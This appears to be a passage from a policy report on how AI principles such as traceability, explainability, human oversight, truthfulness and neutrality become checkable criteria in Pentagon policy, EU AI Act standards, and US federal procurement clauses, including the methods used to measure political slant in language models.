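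The Pentagon does not appear to have withdrawn the principles, but its priorities have changed. In August 2025 it put the research and engineering chief in charge of the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). On January 9, 2026, the department issued three memoranda that set what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls a wartime-speed agenda. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the office to act as a "wartime CDAO" and deliver AI faster, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The headline of Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) is one interpretation of the change.

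President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security revoked some Biden-era provisions but called for responsible use, according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) counts the memorandum as one of two signs of a more cautious policy.

The Department of Defense still listed all five principles on its website in mid-2026, and in March the Department of the Air Force still listed the implementation pathway. Web pages can stay online after a policy lapses, so these listings are weak evidence that anyone applies the principles or the pathway. Directive 3000.09 is better evidence because it still orders officials to write testable requirements that implement the principles, though it is due for revision. The toolkit has no such backing, and the office responsible for promoting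 it now has orders to prioritize speed.

### Complete records and unsafe systems

Of the three properties, traceability was the easiest to make checkable. A single inspector with access to the files can check whether a requirement is linked to a test, whereas testing human judgment or the benefit of explanations takes experiments with people. Lawmakers also find records easy to specify, such as the automatic event logs in the EU's AI Act and the target-selection records in the Senate's draft defense bill.

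A system can have complete records and still be dangerous. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software was doing what its designers had specified, so the trace from requirement to code to test could have been perfect. The danger lay in a requirement that let one sensor trigger the system.

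Defenders of process records can reply that testing alone is not enough for critical software either. Regulators generally expect a catastrophic failure to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without a failure to support that claim. Careful development and review have to provide the assurance that testing cannot, and decades of service suggest that they mostly do for conventional flight software.

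Machine learning has no such service history, and its development records are less useful for predicting what the finished system will do. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft ED-324 standard emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. The agency expects developers to write requirements for measurable characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. These characteristics include the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how fully the data cover the conditions of use. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, argues that a model's behavior "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". The two positions are compatible because test results show how often the model fails, and training records help engineers find out why.

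The FAA's approach implies that a buyer's contract should pair each important record with a measured result. For example, the trace for the runway network should lead to both a document marked "passed" and an error rate in fog, with the number of trials used to measure it.

A buyer could also test whether the records give people the understanding the Pentagon's principle calls for. An engineer from outside the project would have one working day to trace ten reported failures, identifying for each the model version, the relevant training data, the test that should have caught the problem and the official who accepted the result. The buyer could secretly remove a few links beforehand to see whether the engineer notices.

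## How standards bodies write the criteria

An agency would not have enough engineers to design such a test for every purchase, but it can cite a published standard in the contract instead. Committees write most of these standards, and the way a committee reaches agreement affects how checkable its text is.

### Who drafts and who votes

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A supplier who ignores every "should" can still conform, so a committee must use "shall" to make a principle binding. *prEN 18229-1*, CEN's draft European standard on logging, follows this convention by changing "may" to "can" in its copy of the legal definition of an AI system.

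| Body | Who drafts | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE, the engineers' professional association | A working group of volunteers | A balloting group, by at least 75% of votes |
| ISO and IEC, the international bodies | Experts named by national standards bodies | National bodies, with two-thirds of participating members in favor and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies | Experts from national standards bodies, with other groups taking part | National bodies |
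| NIST, the US government's measurement institute | Agency staff | The agency, after public comment |

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports more than 1,000 contributing experts across five working groups and the national bodies. The European Commission has seven registered representatives on the committee, who explain the law and review drafts but do not write the text or vote. Four EU-funded organizations represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and trade unions. The small-business organization leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

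A working group first agrees on a draft. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body. A formal vote normally follows. Throughout, the committee seeks consensus, which standards bodies define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest. Unanimity isn't necessary, but one determined group can delay a clause for months.

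The need for agreement favors vague wording. If one delegation wants suppliers to keep logs for ten years and another wants six months, both can accept "a period appropriate to the system's purpose". The committee gets its "shall" clause, but whoever applies it has to decide how long is appropriate. Agreeing on a number takes longer, and standards are already slow to write. IEEE spent about five years on its transparency standard, 7001, and several generations of AI models can appear in that time.

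### Standards for products and for management

An inspector examines the delivered product to check the properties set by a product standard. Because a management standard sets out how an organization should run itself, an auditor examines the organization instead.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the best-known management standard for AI. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and impacts, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside firm can then certify the company, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for those firms. Suppose the maker of the claims reader promises to review its error rate every quarter, and the reader gets 12% of pages wrong. The company could keep its certificate if managers carry out the reviews and record why they accept the figure, even though the reader would almost certainly fail the 299-trial test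 within the first few dozen pages.

Management standards are still useful where a single test result soon goes out of date. A vendor that updates its model every month needs a reliable way to test each update. An auditor can check that the vendor has one, but the certificate doesn't show whether this month's model is good enough.

The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could support the quality management duty in the EU's AI Act, and ruled it unsuitable because its concept of risk and its overall objective were too different from the Act's. ISO management standards define risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty, which a company can apply to its own goals, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess effects on individuals and society, but a company certified under it could not presume that it met the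 Act.

### Explainability and transparency in four documents

IEEE 7001-2021 comes closest to a test of a delivered system. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the standard's levels of transparency as measurable and testable. The standard defines them separately for five groups of stakeholders: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A buyer can use the levels to assess an existing system or to specify a new one.

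The table paraphrases the levels for users, as the standard's working group described them in 2021. The right-hand column shows grades for an imaginary system that recommends whether a benefits office should grant a claim.

| Level | What users must have | The benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | |
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works, with example scenarios and the behavior to expect | Met: a manual with ten worked claims |
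| 2 | Interactive training in which users can rehearse with the system | Met: a practice mode with invented claims |
| 3 | A function that briefly explains, on request, what the system has just done | Met: a "Why?" button beside each recommendation |
| 4 | A function that explains, on request, what the system would do in a given situation | Not met: staff can't ask about a hypothetical claim |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | Not met |

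The system reaches level 3 for users, and two inspectors would very probably agree on that grade, because each level depends on whether something is present. The system needs a separate grade for each of the other groups. If claimants receive no information about it, its grade for the public is 0. Any system could therefore satisfy a contract that requires only "an IEEE 7001 assessment", because 0 is a valid grade. The contract has to specify the group and the level, such as level 3 for users.

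Most of the levels describe design features. Level 3 requires an explanation but sets no minimum fidelity, so the "Why?" button would qualify for it even if its explanations were wrong. A buyer would have to add the tests of explanations described earlier to the contract separately.

NIST took the opposite approach in its Interagency Report 8312, published in September 2021, which covers the truth of explanations but sets no pass mark. It names four principles:

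- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

NIST kept the principles separate because a system can satisfy one and fail another. For example, a fluent but false explanation could satisfy the first two. The fourth principle is unusual because it covers cases where the system should give no answer. A buyer could test this by submitting claims from a benefit scheme the system wasn't built for. But the report doesn't specify how often the system must decline, how closely an explanation must match the computation, or how many readers must understand it.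 NIST correctly reasons that different audiences need different explanations, but this leaves someone else to supply every number.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, catalogs the objectives that different stakeholders may have for explainability and the methods that can serve them. It is a technical specification, a type of document ISO and IEC use for subjects still under development. An agency could use it before writing a contract to decide whether explanations should help claimants appeal or help engineers find faults. The specification would make a poor contract term, because a supplier could truthfully claim to use a listed method even if the method didn't work on that system.

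| Document | Pass-fail test? | What the buyer must add |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Yes, for the presence of a document or function | The group, the level and a test of whether explanations are true |
| NIST IR 8312 | No | A measure and a threshold for each principle |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | No | An objective, a method and a threshold |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, for the supplier's organization | Every test of the product |

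### What the EU AI Act requires

The largest current attempt to turn such principles into checkable criteria is in the European Union. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Three of the Act's articles largely overlap with the Pentagon's principles of traceability, explainability and human judgment.

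Article 12 requires a system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. An inspector can check for this feature by seeing whether the log exists. A related article requires the logs to be kept for at least six months, one of the few numerical requirements in this part of the Act.

Article 13 of the Act requires a system to be transparent enough for its deployer, the organization using it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that cover a list of topics, including accuracy and known risks. An inspector can check that the instructions cover each topic, but whether the system is transparent enough is open to argument. On explainability, the article requires only that the instructions describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. It sets no minimum for how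 good that information must be.

Article 14, on human oversight, is more detailed than the Pentagon's directive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarizes what overseers must be able to do, including understand the system's limits and stay aware of their own tendency to over-trust it. The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires that they be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar means. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. An inspector can test the stop button and count the confirmations, but the count doesn't show whether both people examined the match, and overseers' awareness of over-trust is much harder to inspect.

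The legislators left the technical detail to harmonised standards, as the EU has done for product safety since 1985. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a supplier that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity. An authority that thinks the system breaks the law then has to overcome that presumption. Following the standard is voluntary, but a supplier that does not follow it has to show that the system meets the requirements in another way. For most high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, the supplier assesses the system itself, so the standard's wording may be the only detailed criterion anyone applies before the system goes on sale.

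The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) sets out the committee's instructions, which cover ten areas, including logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Where applicable, the standards must include "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods for testing compliance. The Commission will also review finished standards against a checklist: the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product instead of the company's competence or resources. These conditions are very close to this report's definition of a checkable criterion.

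The instructions on accuracy are looser. Standards must require suppliers to choose their own accuracy metrics and levels, declare them and measure them reliably, while ensuring that accuracy is "appropriate". Two inspectors could agree that a system meets its declared accuracy of 80% and still disagree about whether 80% is enough. On robustness, *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that standards should set clear requirements and let suppliers select the relevant disturbances, tests, metrics and thresholds within them. Leaving these choices to suppliers suits a standard meant for every kind of AI, but a public buyer who wants 99% accuracy will have to write that into the contract.

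### The missed deadlines

The Commission made its first request in May 2023. By September 2024, CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. In April 2025, they told Euronews (2025) that the work, due that August, would extend into 2026. Two months later, the Commission issued its new request with a deadline of August 31, 2025, which gave the committee 69 days to finish.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with comments in the next version. The bodies called this exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned of damage to consensus and serious unintended consequences, while supporters replied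 that the enquiry kept the process open. People can still object during the enquiry, but a flaw they spot could remain in the version that suppliers rely on.

The delay in the standards then helped to postpone the law's high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed applying these duties only once standards and other support were in place, as ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The EU's legislators chose fixed dates instead. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery or medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) list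 late standards and late preparations by national authorities among the reasons for a heavier compliance burden than expected.

The amendment also loosened a few duties. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets smaller companies submit simplified technical documentation and requires quality management in proportion to a company's size, but every supplier must still be rigorous enough for its systems to comply. Auditors could easily disagree about how much a 30-person company may leave out.

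### The state of the drafts

By December 2026, one standard, EN 18286, had completed the whole process. It covers quality management systems, the subject of the Act's Article 17. The draft went to enquiry in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on July 12, 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The citation took effect almost three and a half years after the first request.

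EN 18286 gives suppliers legal certainty about Article 17, but it is a management standard. It covers governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, so a supplier can follow it fully without showing that any particular system is accurate or that anyone can oversee it. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" is therefore too strong.

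The standards on the system itself are further behind. In December 2025, *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisor AESIA, still listed logging, transparency and human oversight as a single draft. By July 2026 the committee had split that draft into three. All three were still under development, as were the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity, bias and data quality, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body.

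The logging draft reached its enquiry on May 28, 2026, more than 15 months after its due date, and part of its text is public. Clause 5.2.1 requires that an AI system "shall be designed and implemented with the technical capability to automatically record events" throughout its life cycle. An inspector can run the system and look for the log. But the draft defines an event as a change of state of any type, so a log that recorded only the system being switched on and off would arguably satisfy that sentence. The rest of the clause narrows the requirement by listing what the log must make possible, such as identifying risky situations and monitoring the system after sale.

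Clause 5.2.2 leaves the main decision to the supplier, who must determine the level of traceability "appropriate to its intended purpose". The word "appropriate" also caused the trouble in the weapons directive, but here the committee has added a table that ties extra duties to the kind of harm that could occur. If the harm is irreversible, the supplier must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

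Suppose the benefits system wrongly refuses a claim, the family loses its home, and appeals take 14 months. The Act's six-month minimum would let the supplier delete the log long before the appeal ended. Under the draft, an inspector could argue that six months is too short because appeals take longer. The supplier could reply that compensation makes the harm reversible. The table helps by turning a dispute about what is appropriate into a narrower one about a particular harm, but it does not provide a checkable criterion.

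The draft also defines traceability more narrowly than the aviation standards do. The logs must record enough about how the system was functioning for an authority or the supplier to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An official could use such logs to confirm that the approved version had processed the family's claim, and that the claim was of a type the system was intended to handle, without learning why the system recommended refusal.

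The draft standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared in Germany in August 2026 and is more specific than the Pentagon's directive. Its table of contents lists separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state, so each action in Article 14 of the EU AI Act becomes something to demonstrate. It also distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the fact, and includes a clause for systems too fast for a person to intervene in real time.

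The standard also has a clause on testing for automation bias. It could be the first widely used standard to require something like the planted-error test, but it covers automation bias in less than a page. To be checkable, the clause would have to specify how many wrong outputs the testers plant and what share the overseers must catch, or at least require the supplier to set both figures before the test.

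CEN plans to publish the logging standard on May 30, 2027. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. At the same pace, suppliers would get a presumption of conformity for logging around the start of September, three months before the duties apply. The Commission's request expires on February 28, 2027, so it will need another extension even if the committee publishes on schedule. The logging draft relies on standards for risk management and for the technical details of AI logs, both unfinished in July 2026, and a delay to either could delay the logging standard.

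### Industry influence, value choices and access

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards and that the public has a right to know whom the experts writing them work for, since the standards have legal effect.

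The Commission replied in February 2026 that companies' active role is reasonable because they have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This figure is weak evidence against the complaint, because "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients, which was one of the complainant's worries, and a head count doesn't show who has the time to write and defend text. The Commission also acknowledged that it has no official statistics and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

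Money probably matters as much as numbers. The EU gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, and the consumer organization €1.37 million. A large AI company could spend more than that on a few engineers. The Commission rejected applying its own conflict-of-interest rules to the committee because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI supplier. Publishing affiliations would exclude nobody, but the Commission said the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need study.

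A deeper objection, which also applies to fairness metrics, is that engineers end up settling questions of value. The logging draft counts interference with fundamental rights as a harm, so whoever decides which harms are irreversible is making a judgment about rights. The Commission answers that it checks each standard against the law before citing it, and that the European Parliament or a member state can object afterward. These are real checks, and an interim review of all the drafts in February 2025 found problems with their level of detail. But the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with technical content that meets the legal objectives, and many value choices look like technical content. Where the committee avoids a choice by writing "appropriate", the decision passes to the supplier, who is less accountable to the public than the committee.

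The third complaint is about access. DIN sells the human oversight draft from €105.20, and understanding it fully also requires the standards it refers to. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission reads the ruling as covering standards only after their citation, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions remain closed, partly to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Defenders can point to the public enquiry, during which some national bodies let registered users read drafts for free. But a citizen who wants to know why a threshold disappeared between two drafts has no right to see the minutes.

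The European Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026, found no maladministration, and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman also made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness, but CEN and CENELEC are private organizations that set their own rules of procedure.

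## Truth-seeking and neutrality as federal contract terms

The US government took two new properties, truth-seeking and neutrality, from a presidential order to a contract clause in about 15 months without using a standards body. Europe's standards committee, by comparison, had worked for more than five years by the time suppliers could rely on its first AI standard. President Trump signed the executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

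The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires the model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its responses in favor of "ideological dogmas". The order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

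An agency can test much of truth-seeking. It can ask questions with known answers and count the errors, as it would with the claims reader. It can also test whether a model flags uncertainty where it should, by mixing 200 questions that reliable sources settle with 200 that they don't. A model that flags uncertainty on 150 of the unsettled questions (75%) and 20 of the settled ones (10%) distinguishes the two fairly well, while one that hedges on everything would flag 100% of both.

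Neutrality is much harder to test because people disagree about which views are dogmas. The ban on encoding judgments also depends on what the developer intended, which nobody can read from an output. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the order required the implementing guidance to acknowledge technical limits and to let vendors instead be open about ideological judgments by disclosing evaluations, specifications or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

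### What the budget office told agencies to request

The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, issued the guidance on December 11, 2025, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum repeats the two principles without the reference to DEI. It defines "large language model" but not "truthful", "partisan" or "ideological dogma", but agencies must still obtain enough information from a vendor to determine whether a model complies.

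The rules cover every language model an agency buys, whatever its intended use. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. Models under a free, open-source license are also exempt, but agencies should still check them before use.

| What the agency asks for | Status | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Must request | Record |
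| Model, system or data card summarizing training, risks and test scores | Must request | Record |
| User guides, tutorials or similar resources | Must request | Record |
| A channel for reporting outputs that violate the principles | Must request | Design feature |
| Details of training, system prompts, content filters and adversarial testing | May request | Record |
| Changes made to comply with foreign rules, or added by a reseller | May request | Record |
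| Results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, and benchmark scores | May request | Measured result |
| Adjustable instructions, tools for comparing models, citation of sources | May request | Design feature |
| The agency's own decision that the model complies | Must make | Approval step |

Three of the four required items are documents that most large developers already publish, and a general email inbox satisfies the fourth. A card may contain test scores, but Vought doesn't specify which ones. Bias results are on the optional list, so vendors have to supply them only if the agency asks. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* omitted this condition when it described the memo as directing vendors to measure and disclose political bias. If the agency does ask, the vendor runs the test, and no score counts as a failure. The memo also doesn't name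 the official who must decide on approval.

Vought had practical reasons for asking for so little. Agencies often buy a model through a reseller or as part of a larger software package, and the seller may know little about how the developer trained it. The memo therefore lets agencies adjust their requests to the seller's position and advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. It also notes that the principles matter more for some uses than others. For a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than neutrality.

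Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they use an option to extend. A contract with a one-year base period and four optional years would get the terms within a year. A three-year contract with no options, signed in November 2025, could run to its end without them. It would also outlast the memo, which expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it. In Lawfare, Merve Hickok criticized the weak scrutiny of existing contracts and the reliance on vendors' self-evaluations.

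Agencies should also identify the relevant disclosure requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor that withholds a required system card has clearly breached the contract, but one whose card reports a poor bias score has not, unless the contract sets a minimum score.

### Three versions of a contract clause

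The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies order from, so one GSA clause can reach a large part of the federal market. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the first draft of its clause, came out on March 6, 2026, and went much further than M-26-04. It kept DEI as the example of a dogma and applied the principles to AI systems in general. It required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system followed the principles, and made them responsible for models owned by other companies. The draft also included a license for "any lawful Government purpose", similar to the "any lawful use" terms in defense contracts.

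The March draft added the measured results that M-26-04 had left optional, but had the government do the measuring. Agencies could test a system at any time with their own benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", without having to reveal the data or methods. The law firm Baker Botts objected that the clause gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. It warned that a company's tests for demographic bias, which some states increasingly require, might count as prohibited ideology.

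Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, but GSA's draft also let the government hide the scoring rule and the pass mark. Without those, a vendor can't tell what standard to aim for, and a second inspector can't check the first one's verdict.

Even groups sympathetic to the administration's goals disliked the draft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argued that the clause would undermine its own goals and President Trump's wider AI policy. GSA published a second version on June 17. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that this version dropped the reference to DEI but specified that a contractor might embed partisan judgments through the choice of training data, fine-tuning, reference documents, system prompts or other configuration. The new wording was more concrete,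 because an inspector can read a system prompt. The choice of training data is harder to judge, since every selection favors some sources over others and the inspector would still have to show intent. GSA asked the public five questions about the draft's scope, definitions, supply chain and foreign control, none of which mentioned neutrality.

The June draft was also more lenient toward contractors. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, and it protected trade secrets. But its duties still applied to the whole supply chain, including companies that, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out, might not be party to the main contract.

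That was a central complaint in the more than 75 comments GSA received by August, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's "probabilistic AI system" does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, wrote that contractors in such roles "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". A reseller can add a system prompt or a filter, but it can't retrain someone else's model or find out what the developer intended.

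GSA released the final text at the end of September. Will (2026) describes a much narrower duty in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Duty, with DEI as the example of a dogma | Duty, without DEI | No separate duty |
| Truthfulness | Must be truthful | Must prioritize accuracy | "Reasonable efforts" toward factual, accurate answers |
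| Government may suspend use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's share of the cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped | At most 25% of the affected order |

Under a "reasonable efforts" standard, a false answer no longer proves a breach by itself. An inspector instead examines what the contractor did to prevent it, using test plans, training records and corrections as evidence. The wording on uncertainty is less clear. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to make the model respond factually "and must acknowledge uncertainty" where information is incomplete. A lawyer could read the second "must" either as a strict duty that a single overconfident answer would breach or as part of the same duty to use reasonable efforts.

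The revised clause also keeps some of the old text. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although GSA cut the list of principles from the clause. The government also keeps its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". A contractor must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias or makes outputs less truthful. Without an agreed measure, a vendor that never tests for bias may have nothing to report, while a competitor that does test has to disclose what it finds.

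### Who is using the terms

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its own acquisition regulation before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. It covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA planned to add it on November 6 to the Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog of standing contracts from which agencies order. GSA still has to publish a formal rule and take comments on it.

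*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's contracting policy chief, sent to acquisition leaders on October 20. The first is a memorandum in which the office that needs the model selects the disclosures to require. The second gives standard wording for telling bidders which documents to submit, and the third is contract language for the statement of work. Tenaglia called compliance mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording to the context and risk of the purchase. Like M-26-04 itself, the templates concern documents, and they turn the memo's list into text that a contracting officer can paste into a solicitation.

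Outsiders can't easily see how agencies apply the terms in practice. M-26-04 has required the terms in every new solicitation for a language model since December 2025, but it doesn't require agencies to publish what they asked for or received. There appears to be no public case of an agency rejecting, suspending or terminating a model for violating the principles.

### Measuring political slant

An agency that wanted to measure a model's neutrality could choose from several methods. The simplest is to give the model a political questionnaire written for people. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 such tests to 24 conversational models, and most of the models scored left of center on most of the tests.

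*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) showed how unstable such results can be. The study used the Political Compass Test, which asks people how far they agree with 62 propositions. Models often declined to pick an answer unless the prompt forced them to, and their answers changed depending on how the prompt forced the choice. The answers changed again when the models could respond in their own words, as they do for real users.

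A second method is to have people judge ordinary answers. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed 10,007 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, followed by xAI's, and the weakest in Google's.

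Developers tend to prefer a third method, similar to the "prompt pairs" that Vought gives as an example of a bias test. The tester asks a model to do the same task for opposing sides, such as writing one essay for a carbon tax and another against it, and a grader compares the quality of the two answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with one of Anthropic's own models as the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

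xAI thus did badly in one study and very well in the other. Part of the reason is that Anthropic tested a newer model, but the two methods also measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for both sides and still lean one way when someone asks a direct question. Perceived slant depends on the audience as well. If a model answers that human activity has caused most recent warming, some readers will see a left-wing answer, yet the truth-seeking principle requires it. A contract that demanded a low perceived slant could then penalize a correct answer.

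A measured bias rate also depends on which responses are counted. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) described a test of about 500 prompts, some of them emotionally charged, on 100 topics. It separately estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to users showed any sign of political bias. Most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics. If 1% of conversations were political and 1% of the answers in those were biased, the overall rate would be 0.01%, but users with political questions would get biased answers 1% of the time.

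Graders also disagree. Anthropic noted that people agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar comparison, while AI graders agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. If the 1,350 pairs were independent, a score of 94% would have a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The real margin is wider because many pairs share a topic. If a contract set the pass mark at 95%, a model that scored 94% might have passed with a different grader or different topics.

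An agency could fix the topics, the prompts, the grader's instructions and the pass mark in advance. That would give it a checkable criterion for even-handed treatment of the listed topics. As with fairness metrics, though, whoever picked the topics would be making a political choice.

### Disclosure or discretion

These disagreements support the view that the government can't credibly require more than disclosure. An inspector can check a system prompt for instructions to favor a party or avoid a subject, but can't confirm that a model is neutral. A buyer that knows what the vendor trained, filtered and tested can also run tests suited to its own work. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the neutrality wording with "Hallelujah" and told Will that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically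 and contractually".

Disclosure still leaves out a lot. A prompt shows the vendor's instructions to the model, but a slant can also come from training data or from the people who rated the model's answers. Vendors also choose which tests to run and can publish only the flattering results. An agency could reduce selective reporting by naming the test and requiring the full results, which M-26-04 already allows.

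Critics on the other side worry more about what agencies might do than about what they can't find out. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship because agencies could withhold contracts from companies that didn't match their own idea of truth and neutrality. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that "ideological content" means different things to different people and could become a way to reject vendors over content that officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left less room for this than the drafts did, but still allowed an official some room "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor".

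A vendor might give in to an agency's objection long before the agency would terminate the contract. Suppose an official objects that a model's summary of the evidence on immigration and crime is ideological. The vendor has no score or threshold to cite in response, and the agency can suspend the model during the dispute. Changing the answer may be cheaper than defending it, and if the vendor changes it for all its customers, the public gets the altered answer too.

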